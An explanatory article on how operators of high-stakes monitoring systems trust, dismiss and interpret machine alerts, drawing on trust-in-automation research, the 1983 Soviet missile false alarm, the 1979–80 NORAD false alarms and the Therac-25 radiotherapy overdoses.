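# How operators of high-stakes monitoring systems trust, dismiss and interpret machine messages

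## What monitoring operators do and what tone means in a machine message

A monitoring operator watches a process with the help of a machine and acts when something goes wrong. Air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, emergency dispatchers, missile-warning officers and network security analysts all do this work. The machine usually reports in a few words, a code or a sound, and the operator has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, treat that decision mainly as a matter of trust. Some also ask whether the way a message is delivered affects the response, for example whether people believe a polite message more readily than a brusque one, or obey a spoken warning that they would have ignored on a screen.

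### The watch

Most of an operator's watch is uneventful. In *Signal Design Handbook*, a guide to alarms written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) compare air traffic control to their own field, anaesthesia. Both alternate long stretches of vigilance with short spells of heavy work, when a mistake can kill. Network analysts face a different kind of monotony. They receive many alerts, most of them false positives, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023).

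Staying attentive is hard when little happens. In Mackworth's early experiments, which *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) treats as the foundation of vigilance research, people watched a simulated radar display for rare signals and became markedly worse at detecting them within the first half hour. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change it made. The gaps between changes ran from 8 to 92 seconds, and people reacted more slowly after the longer ones. The sample was small, and even the longest gap was far shorter than the days that can pass between real emergencies.

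The machine also processes the raw data before the operator sees the result. In a nuclear plant, software compares each sensor reading with a limit, filters out momentary noise, checks related sensors against one another and may hide alarms that do not matter in the plant's current state. In its 2020 guidelines for reviewing control rooms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects operators to confirm that an alarm is valid before they act on it, so it wants them to be able to look up the readings behind it. Good operators also look for problems themselves. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin point out that air traffic controllers scan their traffic constantly and often resolve a conflict before any alert appears.

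### One alert and its four outcomes

In a hypothetical chemical plant, pump 2 pushes cooling water around a reactor vessel. When the pressure at the pump's outlet drops below 3 bar, the control room operator's screen shows PUMP 2 DISCH PRESS LOW ("disch" for discharge). Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions about whether a signal is present, allows four outcomes.

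| | Alert appears | No alert appears |
|---|---|---|
| The pump has failed | True alert | Miss |
| The pump is working | False alert, perhaps from a broken sensor | Correct silence |

An alarm can be correct and still require no action. Suppose a technician shut pump 2 down at midnight for maintenance. The pressure really is low and the sensor is sound, but nobody needs to do anything. Air traffic specialists call this a nuisance alarm, and it is common. Friedman-Berg and Allendoerfer (2008), whose figures Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route control required no intervention. A nuisance alarm can feel exactly like a false one to the person on shift. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, compare it to a smoke detector that works properly but goes off over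 burnt toast. The NRC's remedy is to raise the low-pressure alarm only when the pump is supposed to be running.

### Trust, and what operators do with it

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives a widely used definition of trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using a machine's output, or its silence, as a guide to action. Trust and reliance can easily differ. An operator may trust the pump alert but not act on it because three other alarms arrived first. A colleague who distrusts the alert may still check the pump, because an unnecessary check does less harm than an overheated reactor.

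Compliance is narrower than reliance and means acting on an alert when it comes. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished the two as different responses to a warning system. Ruskin and colleagues explain that reliance, in this usage, covers only the belief that no alert means no action is needed. The distinction is useful because one person can make both kinds of mistake. For example, a crew may run to the pump at every alert but never check the flow meter when there is no alert.

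Calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a machine and how reliable the machine is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. A single level of trust can be too high in some conditions and too low in others. Suppose the pressure alert is right nine times in ten at full power but once in ten during start-up, when low pressure is normal. An operator who always gives it even odds believes it too little at full power and too much during start-up.

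Lee and See describe the resulting errors with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, in conditions where its designers' assumptions no longer hold. *Disuse* is relying on it too little, by rejecting a machine that could have helped. An operator misuses an alarm by shutting down a healthy pump because a broken sensor reported low pressure, or by overlooking a dead pump because no alert came. Muting a reliable alarm after two bad nights is disuse. Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence, makes misuse more likely.

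Whether operators rely on a machine depends on more than trust. Lee and See also list workload, the effort of using the machine, the perceived risk, the operator's confidence in his or her own skill and the time available. Self-confidence has a strong influence, and people who trust themselves and doubt the machine tend to take manual control. Workload can also be decisive. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people other tasks while they monitored a highly reliable system, they were worse at detecting its failures. In an earlier study by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), people who only had to monitor caught almost all of the failures.

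### Three routes to trust

Lee and See argue that people form trust through analysis, analogy and feeling, all of which can operate together.

Analysis means weighing what the operator knows about how often the alert has been right, how the sensor works and when it tends to fail. The effect of a machine's faults on trust is regular enough to model. Lee and Moray (1994), working with a simulated plant, used an equation in which a fault lowers trust most at first and by less and less afterwards. The equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. But analysis takes effort, and Lee and See doubt that experts on the job do much conscious calculation.

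Judging a machine by analogy takes less effort. The operator places it in a familiar category, such as certified instruments or gadgets recommended by an experienced colleague, and trusts it as much as other members of that category. The operator relies on rules, roles and reputation instead of direct experience. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995), false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that the false alarm rate was lower than it really was counteracted the slowing.

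People respond emotionally when a machine meets or breaks their expectations, often before they make any deliberate judgement. Lee and See give feeling the largest role. In their model, it influences analysis more than the reverse, partly because emotion directs attention when there is too much to think through. They quote a boiler operator, interviewed by Zuboff in the 1980s, who used to judge the furnace by its sound and the colour of its fire and felt uneasy once a computer distanced him from both.

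Tone could therefore affect how operators behave. An operator who judged the machine only by its record would have no reason to care whether the pump alert included the word "please". But operators may class a machine as a helpful colleague if its messages are courteous, or as another gauge if it sends clipped codes. Miller (2002) introduced the idea of automation etiquette, meaning how far a machine's manner fits what people expect of a considerate colleague. Drawing on this idea, Lee and See suggest that people may infer from a machine's good manners how well it will perform, and warn that the inference can be wrong. A breach of ordinary conversational rules can also irritate people and lower their trust.

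Much of this argument applies findings about trust between people to trust in machines, and Lee and See acknowledge that the two differ. A pump alarm, for example, has no intentions and no awareness of whether the operator trusts it. They still think the extension is reasonable because people respond socially to computers in many experiments, and more so when the computer talks.

### What tone consists of

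Tone is the attitude or urgency that a person reads into a message from its wording, length, timing, voice and stated certainty. The writer may not have intended it. For example, the engineer who wrote PUMP 2 DISCH PRESS LOW may have abbreviated it only because messages were limited to twenty-four characters.

**Wording** includes whether a message is phrased as a command or as information, and whether it is polite or blunt. Lee and See cite studies suggesting that people may obey a command where they would not act on an informational message. Preferences also vary with personality. In work by Nass and Lee (2001), dominant users liked software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users liked software that used phrases like "Perhaps you should do this".

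**Length** determines how much of the reason or context an alert can include, and the right length depends on how much time the operator has to read it.

**Timing** is when the message arrives and what it interrupts. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin write that an alert that comes too early or too late can reduce trust. They also cite Hansen and colleagues (2021), who found that a short delay before low-priority, less reliable signals improved operators' performance.

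**Voice** includes speech, pitch, loudness and rhythm. Colour and flashing are the equivalents on a screen. Hansen and colleagues found that adding recorded speech to emergency alarms shortened response times. *Perception of urgency and alarm design* (2002) reports experiments in which acoustic properties determined how urgent artificial alarms seemed. The result did not carry over to real alarms, probably because listeners already had ideas of what those meant.

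**Stated certainty** differs from other aspects of tone because an operator can check it. If alerts marked "80% likely" prove right four times in five, the figure is information about the machine's record as well as part of the message's tone. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that alarms graded by likelihood helped people divide their attention between two tasks.

A *terse* message consists of a few words or a code, without reasons. A *literal* message gives what a sensor or rule registered, without its meaning for the situation. PUMP 2 DISCH PRESS LOW is both. COOLING LOST is just as terse but not literal, because it interprets the reading. A forty-word paragraph giving the sensor's number, the pressure, the limit and the time would be literal but not terse. Adding words may not help, because the operator needs to know whether pump 2 is supposed to be running, and a literal message of any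 length leaves that out. The NRC's list of what an alarm should supply includes the source, time, priority, limit, current value and immediate actions to take, and only the last of these covers what to do about the reading.

### The same alert in three tones

Each version below rests on the same sensor, gives the same reading and asks for the same check.

| Tone | Text | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | PUMP 2 DISCH PRESS LOW 1.9 BAR. CHECK FLOW. | One chime, at once |
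| Commanding | Warning! Pump 2 pressure is low at 1.9 bar. Check the flow now! | Recorded voice, repeating until the operator presses a key |
| Considerate | Pump 2's discharge pressure looks low: the sensor reads 1.9 bar. Please check the flow when you can. | Soft tone, after the operator stops typing |

Even in this example, the content differs slightly between versions. "Now" and "when you can" imply different things about how long the reactor can wait, and "looks" is less certain than "is". An operator who hurries after the commanding version may be reacting to the tone, or may sensibly have taken "now" as information. Anyone who rewords a real alert faces the same difficulty.

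### Manner against record

Existing results are mixed on how much a message's tone matters compared with the machine's record. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that more urgent warnings raised compliance even when many of the alarms were false, which suggests that tone can partly override a poor record. Research on AI advice suggests that the record matters more. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence shifted people's beliefs about whether it was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied the warmth of a conversational AI, and in every condition between 38% and 44% of participants switched their decision from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted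 reliance. None of those participants was monitoring a high-stakes system, so the results may not transfer.

An operator's response to a message may depend on its tone, the machine's record, the operator's workload and the other evidence at hand. A test to measure how much tone matters would change only the tone, while keeping the pump alert right equally often, the flow meter in view and the workload steady. Experiments can come close to this, but accidents don't allow the comparison, so an investigator who finds a curt message has to ask what the same operator would have done with a courteous one.

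## The Soviet missile warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported, with its highest reliability rating, that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the shift, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and the incident became a famous example of an operator overruling a machine. It is useful here because everything about the message's tone encouraged him to believe it.

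### What Petrov saw

Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow where a crew monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that a siren howled and a big red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, and reports of three more followed. The wording then changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov said he knew he should pick up the phone, but couldn't move.

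The new wording must have felt like an escalation, but it followed from a rule. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the system graded alarms by the size of the apparent attack, and that several launches together produced a "missile attack" warning. These messages were short but not literal, because a satellite had detected bright infrared light and a computer had interpreted it as a launch. A literal message would have given the light's position and brightness and left the crew to work out the cause.

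### How sunlight passed for missiles

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". They watched the edge of the Earth, unlike American warning satellites, which look down on its whole face. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the Soviets chose this view because a missile would stand out against black space once it had climbed five or ten miles. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would also have to pass through so much air to reach the satellite that it would usually be too weak to cause a false alarm.

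The design failed that night because of the satellite's position. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, calculated that Cosmos 1382, almost 32,000 km above northern Europe, was in line with both the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile field in Montana. Such an alignment can occur near the autumn equinox. Their best guess is that the thin air above high clouds absorbed little of the sunlight, and that the clouds reflected it like mirrors instead of scattering it. As one cloud after another reflected the sunlight, the computer counted more launches.

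The cloud explanation is partly conjecture, but Podvig writes that an official commission reached a compatible conclusion, blaming software that misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. If so, the five detections shared a cause, which made them much weaker evidence than five independent sightings.

### Why he did not believe it

Petrov's best-known reason was the number of missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American first strike would be massive, because a small one would leave Soviet forces able to retaliate. In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, he said that anyone launching such an attack would have to be "completely crazy". This reason depended on his beliefs about American strategy, not on the machine's output, so no reliability rating could refute it.

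He also distrusted the system. The Soviet military had formally accepted Oko only in December 1982, and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) notes that it was not fully ready. Petrov knew its weaknesses well because his regular job was improving its software. Yet in GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he remembered being thrilled to work with the latest technology, and he told TIME in 2015 that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms.

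The high rating made Petrov suspect a fault, because he knew roughly what the software could and couldn't establish. Someone unfamiliar with the system would have taken the same rating as a reason to believe the alert. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that one could have passed them all under the circumstances. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes the rating as a figure "3" on the console and reports a later comment that the system could not technically have given its highest rating in those conditions.

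Finally, other sources did not confirm the launches. Radar operators told Petrov that they had registered nothing, and Podvig says that a visual check of the satellite picture did not show missiles either. Ground radars could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon, so they would have shown nothing in the first few minutes even of a real attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. The visual check was better evidence than the radar reports, provided that the crew could have seen a real missile in the picture.

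### Expectation against stated certainty

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how an alert with the highest rating can still be more likely false than true. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of the real risk in 1983.

Suppose a warning system is on watch for ten million nights. An attack comes on 100 of them, and the system detects every one. It also gives a false alarm on about one in a thousand of the other nights. The computer rates every real attack "highest", but it gives half of the false alarms the same rating. Half of the false alarms report five missiles or fewer, but only one in 50 real attacks involves so few.

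| What the operator knows | Nights with an attack | Nights with a false alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm has sounded | 100 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| The rating is "highest" | 100 | 5,000 | About 2% |
| There are five missiles or fewer | 2 | 2,500 | About 0.1% |

The figure in the top row is the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true. It is low because attacks are so rare that even an uncommon fault causes most of the alarms. The top rating doubles the estimated chance of an attack, but the small number of missiles then lowers it to about one in 1,250.

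A machine's stated certainty can outweigh an operator's expectations if its ratings have been reliable. Suppose the computer gave its top rating to only one false alarm in a thousand. An alert rated "highest" would then be real about 91% of the time, and still about 29% of the time if it showed only five missiles. An operator needs to know how often the machine's highest-rated alerts are wrong, just as a user needs to know how often an AI assistant's confident answers are wrong. Petrov could hardly have known this about the warning system, because it had been in service for less than a year.

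Petrov told the BBC that he put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, and told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure the alarm was false. Those odds of an attack are far higher than the invented ones above. At even odds, belief alone can't explain his report, because he also had to choose between the risk of reporting a false attack and the risk of dismissing a real one.

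### Where the accounts differ

Most of what is known about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave a decade or more later. Podvig writes that there is almost no documentary record of Soviet nuclear accidents, and that most of the information comes from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. The incident became public only in the 1990s, when Yury Votintsev, the general who had commanded Soviet missile defence, disclosed it.

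The accounts disagree about what Petrov reported. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, then that he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. Petrov said in an Associated Press interview, published by The Times of Israel as *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), that he told his commander the system was giving false information. Podvig's account resolves much of the disagreement. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, so Petrov could not have withheld it, but he followed it with his assessment that it was false.

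Petrov's accounts of his motives also vary. He told TIME that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. In the Associated Press interview the same year, he said he had had no time to think about that and considered only how reliable the computer's information was.

Sources disagree even about the checks. Chatham House reports that bad weather prevented a visual check, but Podvig says the crew made one and saw no missiles. Chatham House also says readings from other satellites matched the warning, which is hard to reconcile with the sunlight explanation because that depends on the angle of a single satellite. Forden and colleagues note that the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit the following year, so that at least one would always have a view free of reflections.

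### Would the same reasoning have missed a real attack?

Podvig thinks the popular version, in which Petrov's common sense saved the world from a machine, somewhat exaggerates the danger. Soviet procedure called for leaders to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before ordering a launch, and higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. Petrov believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm, because they were professional soldiers trained to obey. But in the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert, only one obeyed. The rest recognised the order as a mistake.

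A correct answer also does not prove that the reasoning was safe. The argument that "nobody starts a war with five missiles" rules out a deliberate first strike by a rational enemy, but not an accidental launch, an unauthorised one or a limited strike. If half of all real attacks in the invented example were small, the table's last row would contain 50 real attacks instead of two. The chance that the alert was real would then be back at about 2%, so the number of missiles would not help the operator judge whether it was real.

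Podvig thinks the Soviet leadership might have let even a single nuclear explosion pass as an accident, so a mistaken dismissal might not have been disastrous for Soviet retaliation. Commanders would still have lost some of their warning time. The rule could also make a false alarm more believable. Forden asks what would have happened if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, since the number of launches, Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning, would then have been a reason to believe it.

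### The American false alarms

Something close to Forden's scenario had already happened in the United States. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed what Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes as the unmistakable signature of an all-out Soviet strike. The attack was simulated. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes test software whose contents had inexplicably reached the live display.

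Officers identified the NORAD alarm of November 9, 1979 as false by comparing the display with the sensors. The number of missiles would not have exposed the error, since the display showed more than 200 from submarines alone. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the events in a report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officials at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, noticed readings that did not fit a mass attack. Satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officers judged the threat false in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Expectations helped here too. Wright says that low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union made people sceptical from the beginning.

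American officers had a routine for such checks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate an odd reading, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four events in that period led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. Warnings were fairly ordinary for these crews, who had plenty of practice in finding innocent explanations.

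A different fault occurred in June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were seeing different figures. The sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. Officers therefore suspected a false alarm from the start.

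SAC acted on the warning without much trust in it. It ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, and did so again when the fault returned three days later. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack. In its advice, the US Department of Defense defended this even for unlikely warnings, since bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape. Complying without much trust made sense as long as the action was easy to reverse, as starting an engine was. Afterwards, SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings before alerting crews in most conditions.

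The incident continued for some time after officers had the sensor readings in view. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the alarm of 3 June 1980 minute by minute. NORAD had assessed the information as false by 2:40 a.m., but at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer convened the more serious threat assessment conference, which lasted until 2:57. Hart and Goldwater say that he did so to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 paper finds that explanation too generous and argues that officers gave random numbers a lot of weight even though their sensors showed no attack. It suggests that their checklists lacked an option for distrusting the display.

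Brown had the opposite worry, and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began amid faulty data, but had no evidence to answer the question because every alarm the crews had practised on was false.

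## Therac-25 and "Malfunction 54"

Something close to what Brown feared happened a few years later in hospitals that used the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, depositions and government files. In three of the accidents, the machine stopped and displayed a short message, and the operator pressed a key to continue.

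### The machine and its console

The Therac-25 produced an electron beam and used it to treat patients in two modes. In electron mode, for tumours near the surface, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, for deeper tumours, the beam current was about 100 times greater. The beam struck a target that converted it into X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable that the computer rotated into place. The main danger was that the strong beam would reach a patient while the turntable was in the wrong position.

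The operator positioned the patient, left the shielded treatment room and typed the prescription at a terminal outside. If the typed values matched those set by hand in the room, the screen showed "verified". Operators had complained that typing took too long, so AECL let them copy values by pressing the return key.

The computer could stop a treatment in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. A "treatment pause" kept the prescription in place, and the operator could resume by pressing P, for "proceed", up to five times before the machine forced a reset. The accompanying message was sometimes just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which identified one of the computer's input channels. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) memo reporting that the operator's manual did not mention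 these codes and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. *Medical Devices* (Leveson, 1995) adds that the messages had been intended only for internal use during development.

### The first Tyler accident

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after the removal of a tumour from his back. He was prescribed 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) in electron mode. The operator was experienced and typed quickly. Most treatments used X-rays, so she typed "x" out of habit, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". She pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

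After a moment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet on the side of the machine listed the code as a "dose input 2" error, which none of the hospital's documents explained. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The dose display indicated that it was too low, showing 6 monitor units, the machine's measure of radiation delivered, out of the 202 requested. The operator pressed P, and the machine stopped again with the same code and reading.

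The patient had felt as if he had received an electric shock or had hot coffee poured on his back. He knew from his earlier treatments that this was wrong, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. He then pounded on the door. The operator had not seen or heard him before then because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

A doctor found intense reddening but suspected only an electric shock. The hospital's physicist found the machine's calibration normal, and staff used the machine for the rest of the day. Later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, in less than a second over an area about a centimetre across. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died five months later.

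### Why the display was wrong

The computer needed about 8 seconds to set the magnets that steered the beam, and because of a programming error, it missed most edits made during that time. The Tyler operator finished her correction within the 8 seconds. The part of the program that positioned the turntable used the corrected entry, but another part had already set the beam for X-rays and did not change it. The patient was therefore hit by an electron beam at the strength used to produce X-rays, without the target and filter in its path and without the magnets spreading it.

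Detectors called ion chambers measured the dose. The beam was too intense for them, so they saturated and gave a low reading.

The plain words and numbers on the screen were more misleading than the error code. "Verified" meant only that two sets of entered values agreed, but an operator could reasonably think it meant the machine was set up for the treatment shown. The 6 displayed as the delivered dose was false. "Malfunction 54" correctly indicated that the dose was either too high or too low, but nobody at the hospital could interpret it.

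### How operators learned to press P

The operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions because the machine stopped so often and for so many reasons. It often reported a low dose rate, and she would turn it back on. A radiation therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. Something was wrong with the machine at most of these stops, so they resembled the nuisance alarms of air traffic control and were not strictly false alarms. Pressing P had also worked, with no consequence worse than inconvenience.

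The operator's training supported this habit. She had learned that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. AECL gave hospitals similar assurances. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a faulty switch, modified the machines and claimed to have improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. A physicist at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited this claim to explain why staff had not blamed the machine for a patient's burns.

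The console also made the stops seem minor. A pause was the less serious of the two kinds of stop, and operators could resume treatment at once by pressing P, which implied that there was nothing to check first. In November 1985, four months before the first Tyler accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three.

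Designers can also make a message harder to dismiss. On the Therac-25, an operator could press the P key to continue without reading anything. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) argues that potentially dangerous actions should be hard to perform and actions that keep a system safe should be easy. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2016) applied a similar idea to computer security. Some of the dialogs tested temporarily blocked a potentially dangerous choice to direct the user's attention to the important information.

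Operators may also have mistaken a new message for a familiar one. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, found that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once. The effect depended on how alike the two looked. A later study, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), found that giving warnings a different appearance or a different way of responding reduced the problem. The participants were ordinary computer users, not radiotherapy operators. But the Therac-25's numbered codes all looked alike and the same key dismissed every pause, and such features were associated with habituation in the experiments.

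"Insensitive" suggests the operator had stopped noticing the messages. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call this desensitization and distinguish it from overload, in which people have too much to sort through. But she may have noticed each message and reasonably concluded from experience that it was harmless. A more striking display might help an operator who had stopped noticing the messages, but it would do little for one who had judged them harmless unless the machine also stopped less often for harmless reasons.

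### The same code three weeks later

AECL engineers tested the machine at Tyler for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54. One reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said AECL staff also told him that they knew of no other overexposures, although the company knew of at least the one in Hamilton. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

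On 11 April the same operator was treating a man for skin cancer on his face. She again typed the wrong mode, corrected it quickly and turned on the beam. "Malfunction 54" appeared. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and her patient moaning for help. She rushed into the room, where he told her he felt "fire" on the side of his face. She went immediately to Hager, who took the machine out of service.

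Hager and the operator then reproduced the fault. The fault depended on how fast she edited the prescription, and Hager had to practise before he could trigger it at will. An AECL engineer failed to reproduce it until Hager told him he had to type quickly.

The wording of the message had not changed, so it can't explain why she responded differently. She could hear the patient, and she had seen what happened to the previous one. Her case alone does not show which mattered more. Two other accidents, in Hamilton and Yakima, provide a little more evidence. The second Yakima overdose had a different software cause, but the operator faced a similar decision.

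| Accident | Message | Dose shown | Sound from the patient | Operator's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, July 1985 | "H-tilt", treatment pause | "No dose" | None reported | Pressed P four times |
| Tyler, March 1986 | "Malfunction 54", treatment pause | 6 of 202 units | None, as the audio monitor was broken | Pressed P once |
| Tyler, April 1986 | "Malfunction 54" | Not reported | Moaning over the intercom | Went to the patient |
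| Yakima, January 1987, first stop | Unclear, treatment pause | None | None reported | Pressed P |
| Yakima, January 1987, second stop | "Flatness" | Only the 7 rads from two earlier film exposures | Speech he could not make out | Went to the patient |

Operators pressed P when they had only the screen to go on, and went to the patient when they heard something. Leveson and Turner reconstructed these few cases partly from later testimony, but the cases suggest that independent evidence from the treatment room affected the operators more than the message did. American missile-warning officers could check a suspicious display against their sensors, but the operator at Tyler in March had no independent source of information except the patient, and she could neither see nor hear him.

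The Hamilton accident is also evidence that the error codes were not solely to blame. The message "No dose" was clear, but it encouraged the operator to try again. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

### What a better message could have changed

Rewording "Malfunction 54" could not have prevented the first dose, because the code appeared only after the machine had delivered it. The operator treating the second Tyler patient did not press P, but the patient died three weeks later from the single dose he had already received.

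Hardware could have prevented the "Malfunction 54" overdoses. The Therac-20, an earlier model, contained the same software error but had independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on. AECL left out some of these hardware protections on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. At the University of Chicago, students who edited prescriptions in unusual ways blew fuses and tripped breakers on a Therac-20, sometimes three times a week, without harming anyone. A blown fuse is even less informative than "Malfunction 54", but an operator cannot dismiss it by pressing a key. Leveson and Turner conclude that the user interface was "really a side issue in the accidents".

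That seems right about the first dose, but a different interface might have reduced the harm afterwards. The first Tyler patient was already getting off the table when the operator pressed P, and requiring a full reset might have given him time to reach the door. A message that mentioned a possible overdose might also have led the hospital to investigate radiation rather than electric shock, and the machine might still have been out of use when the second patient arrived. This is far from certain, because at least one of AECL's own engineers still thought an overdose was impossible, even though they could presumably find out what the code meant.

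Displaying the meaning of "Malfunction 54" instead of the code would probably not have alerted the operator to the overdose. An operator who read "dose too high or too low" beside a reading of 6 out of 202 monitor units would have concluded that the dose was too low. The machine could not have displayed the true dose because its detectors had saturated.

The Therac-25 might still have been able to warn that its dose reading was unreliable. Leveson and Turner describe a circuit that checked each radiation pulse and shut off the beam after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. They also give 0.3 seconds as the delay before the beam shut off in the accidents, so this circuit probably stopped the beam at Tyler. If so, the machine had detected pulses that were too strong even though its dose display read 6. A hypothetical warning is "BEAM STOPPED, PULSE TOO HIGH. DOSE READING MAY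 BE WRONG. CHECK PATIENT." One FDA memo proposed a warning for saturated ion chambers, along with error messages that operators could understand.

Such a warning would have to be rare. If it had appeared at each of the 40 stops on a bad day, operators would probably have learned to dismiss it too. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient visit.

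The most useful message would have come before the beam turned on. The turntable position did not match the beam settings, but the software apparently had no check for this. If it had compared them, it could have withheld the "beam ready" message.

AECL's first notice to hospitals after the Tyler accidents had a similar weakness. In it, AECL told them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and tape the switch contacts open, but did not describe the defect or the danger. The FDA objected that the letter's "tone is not commensurate with the urgency" and demanded a new one. The missing information was as much of a problem as the tone, because without it readers could not judge the urgency for themselves.

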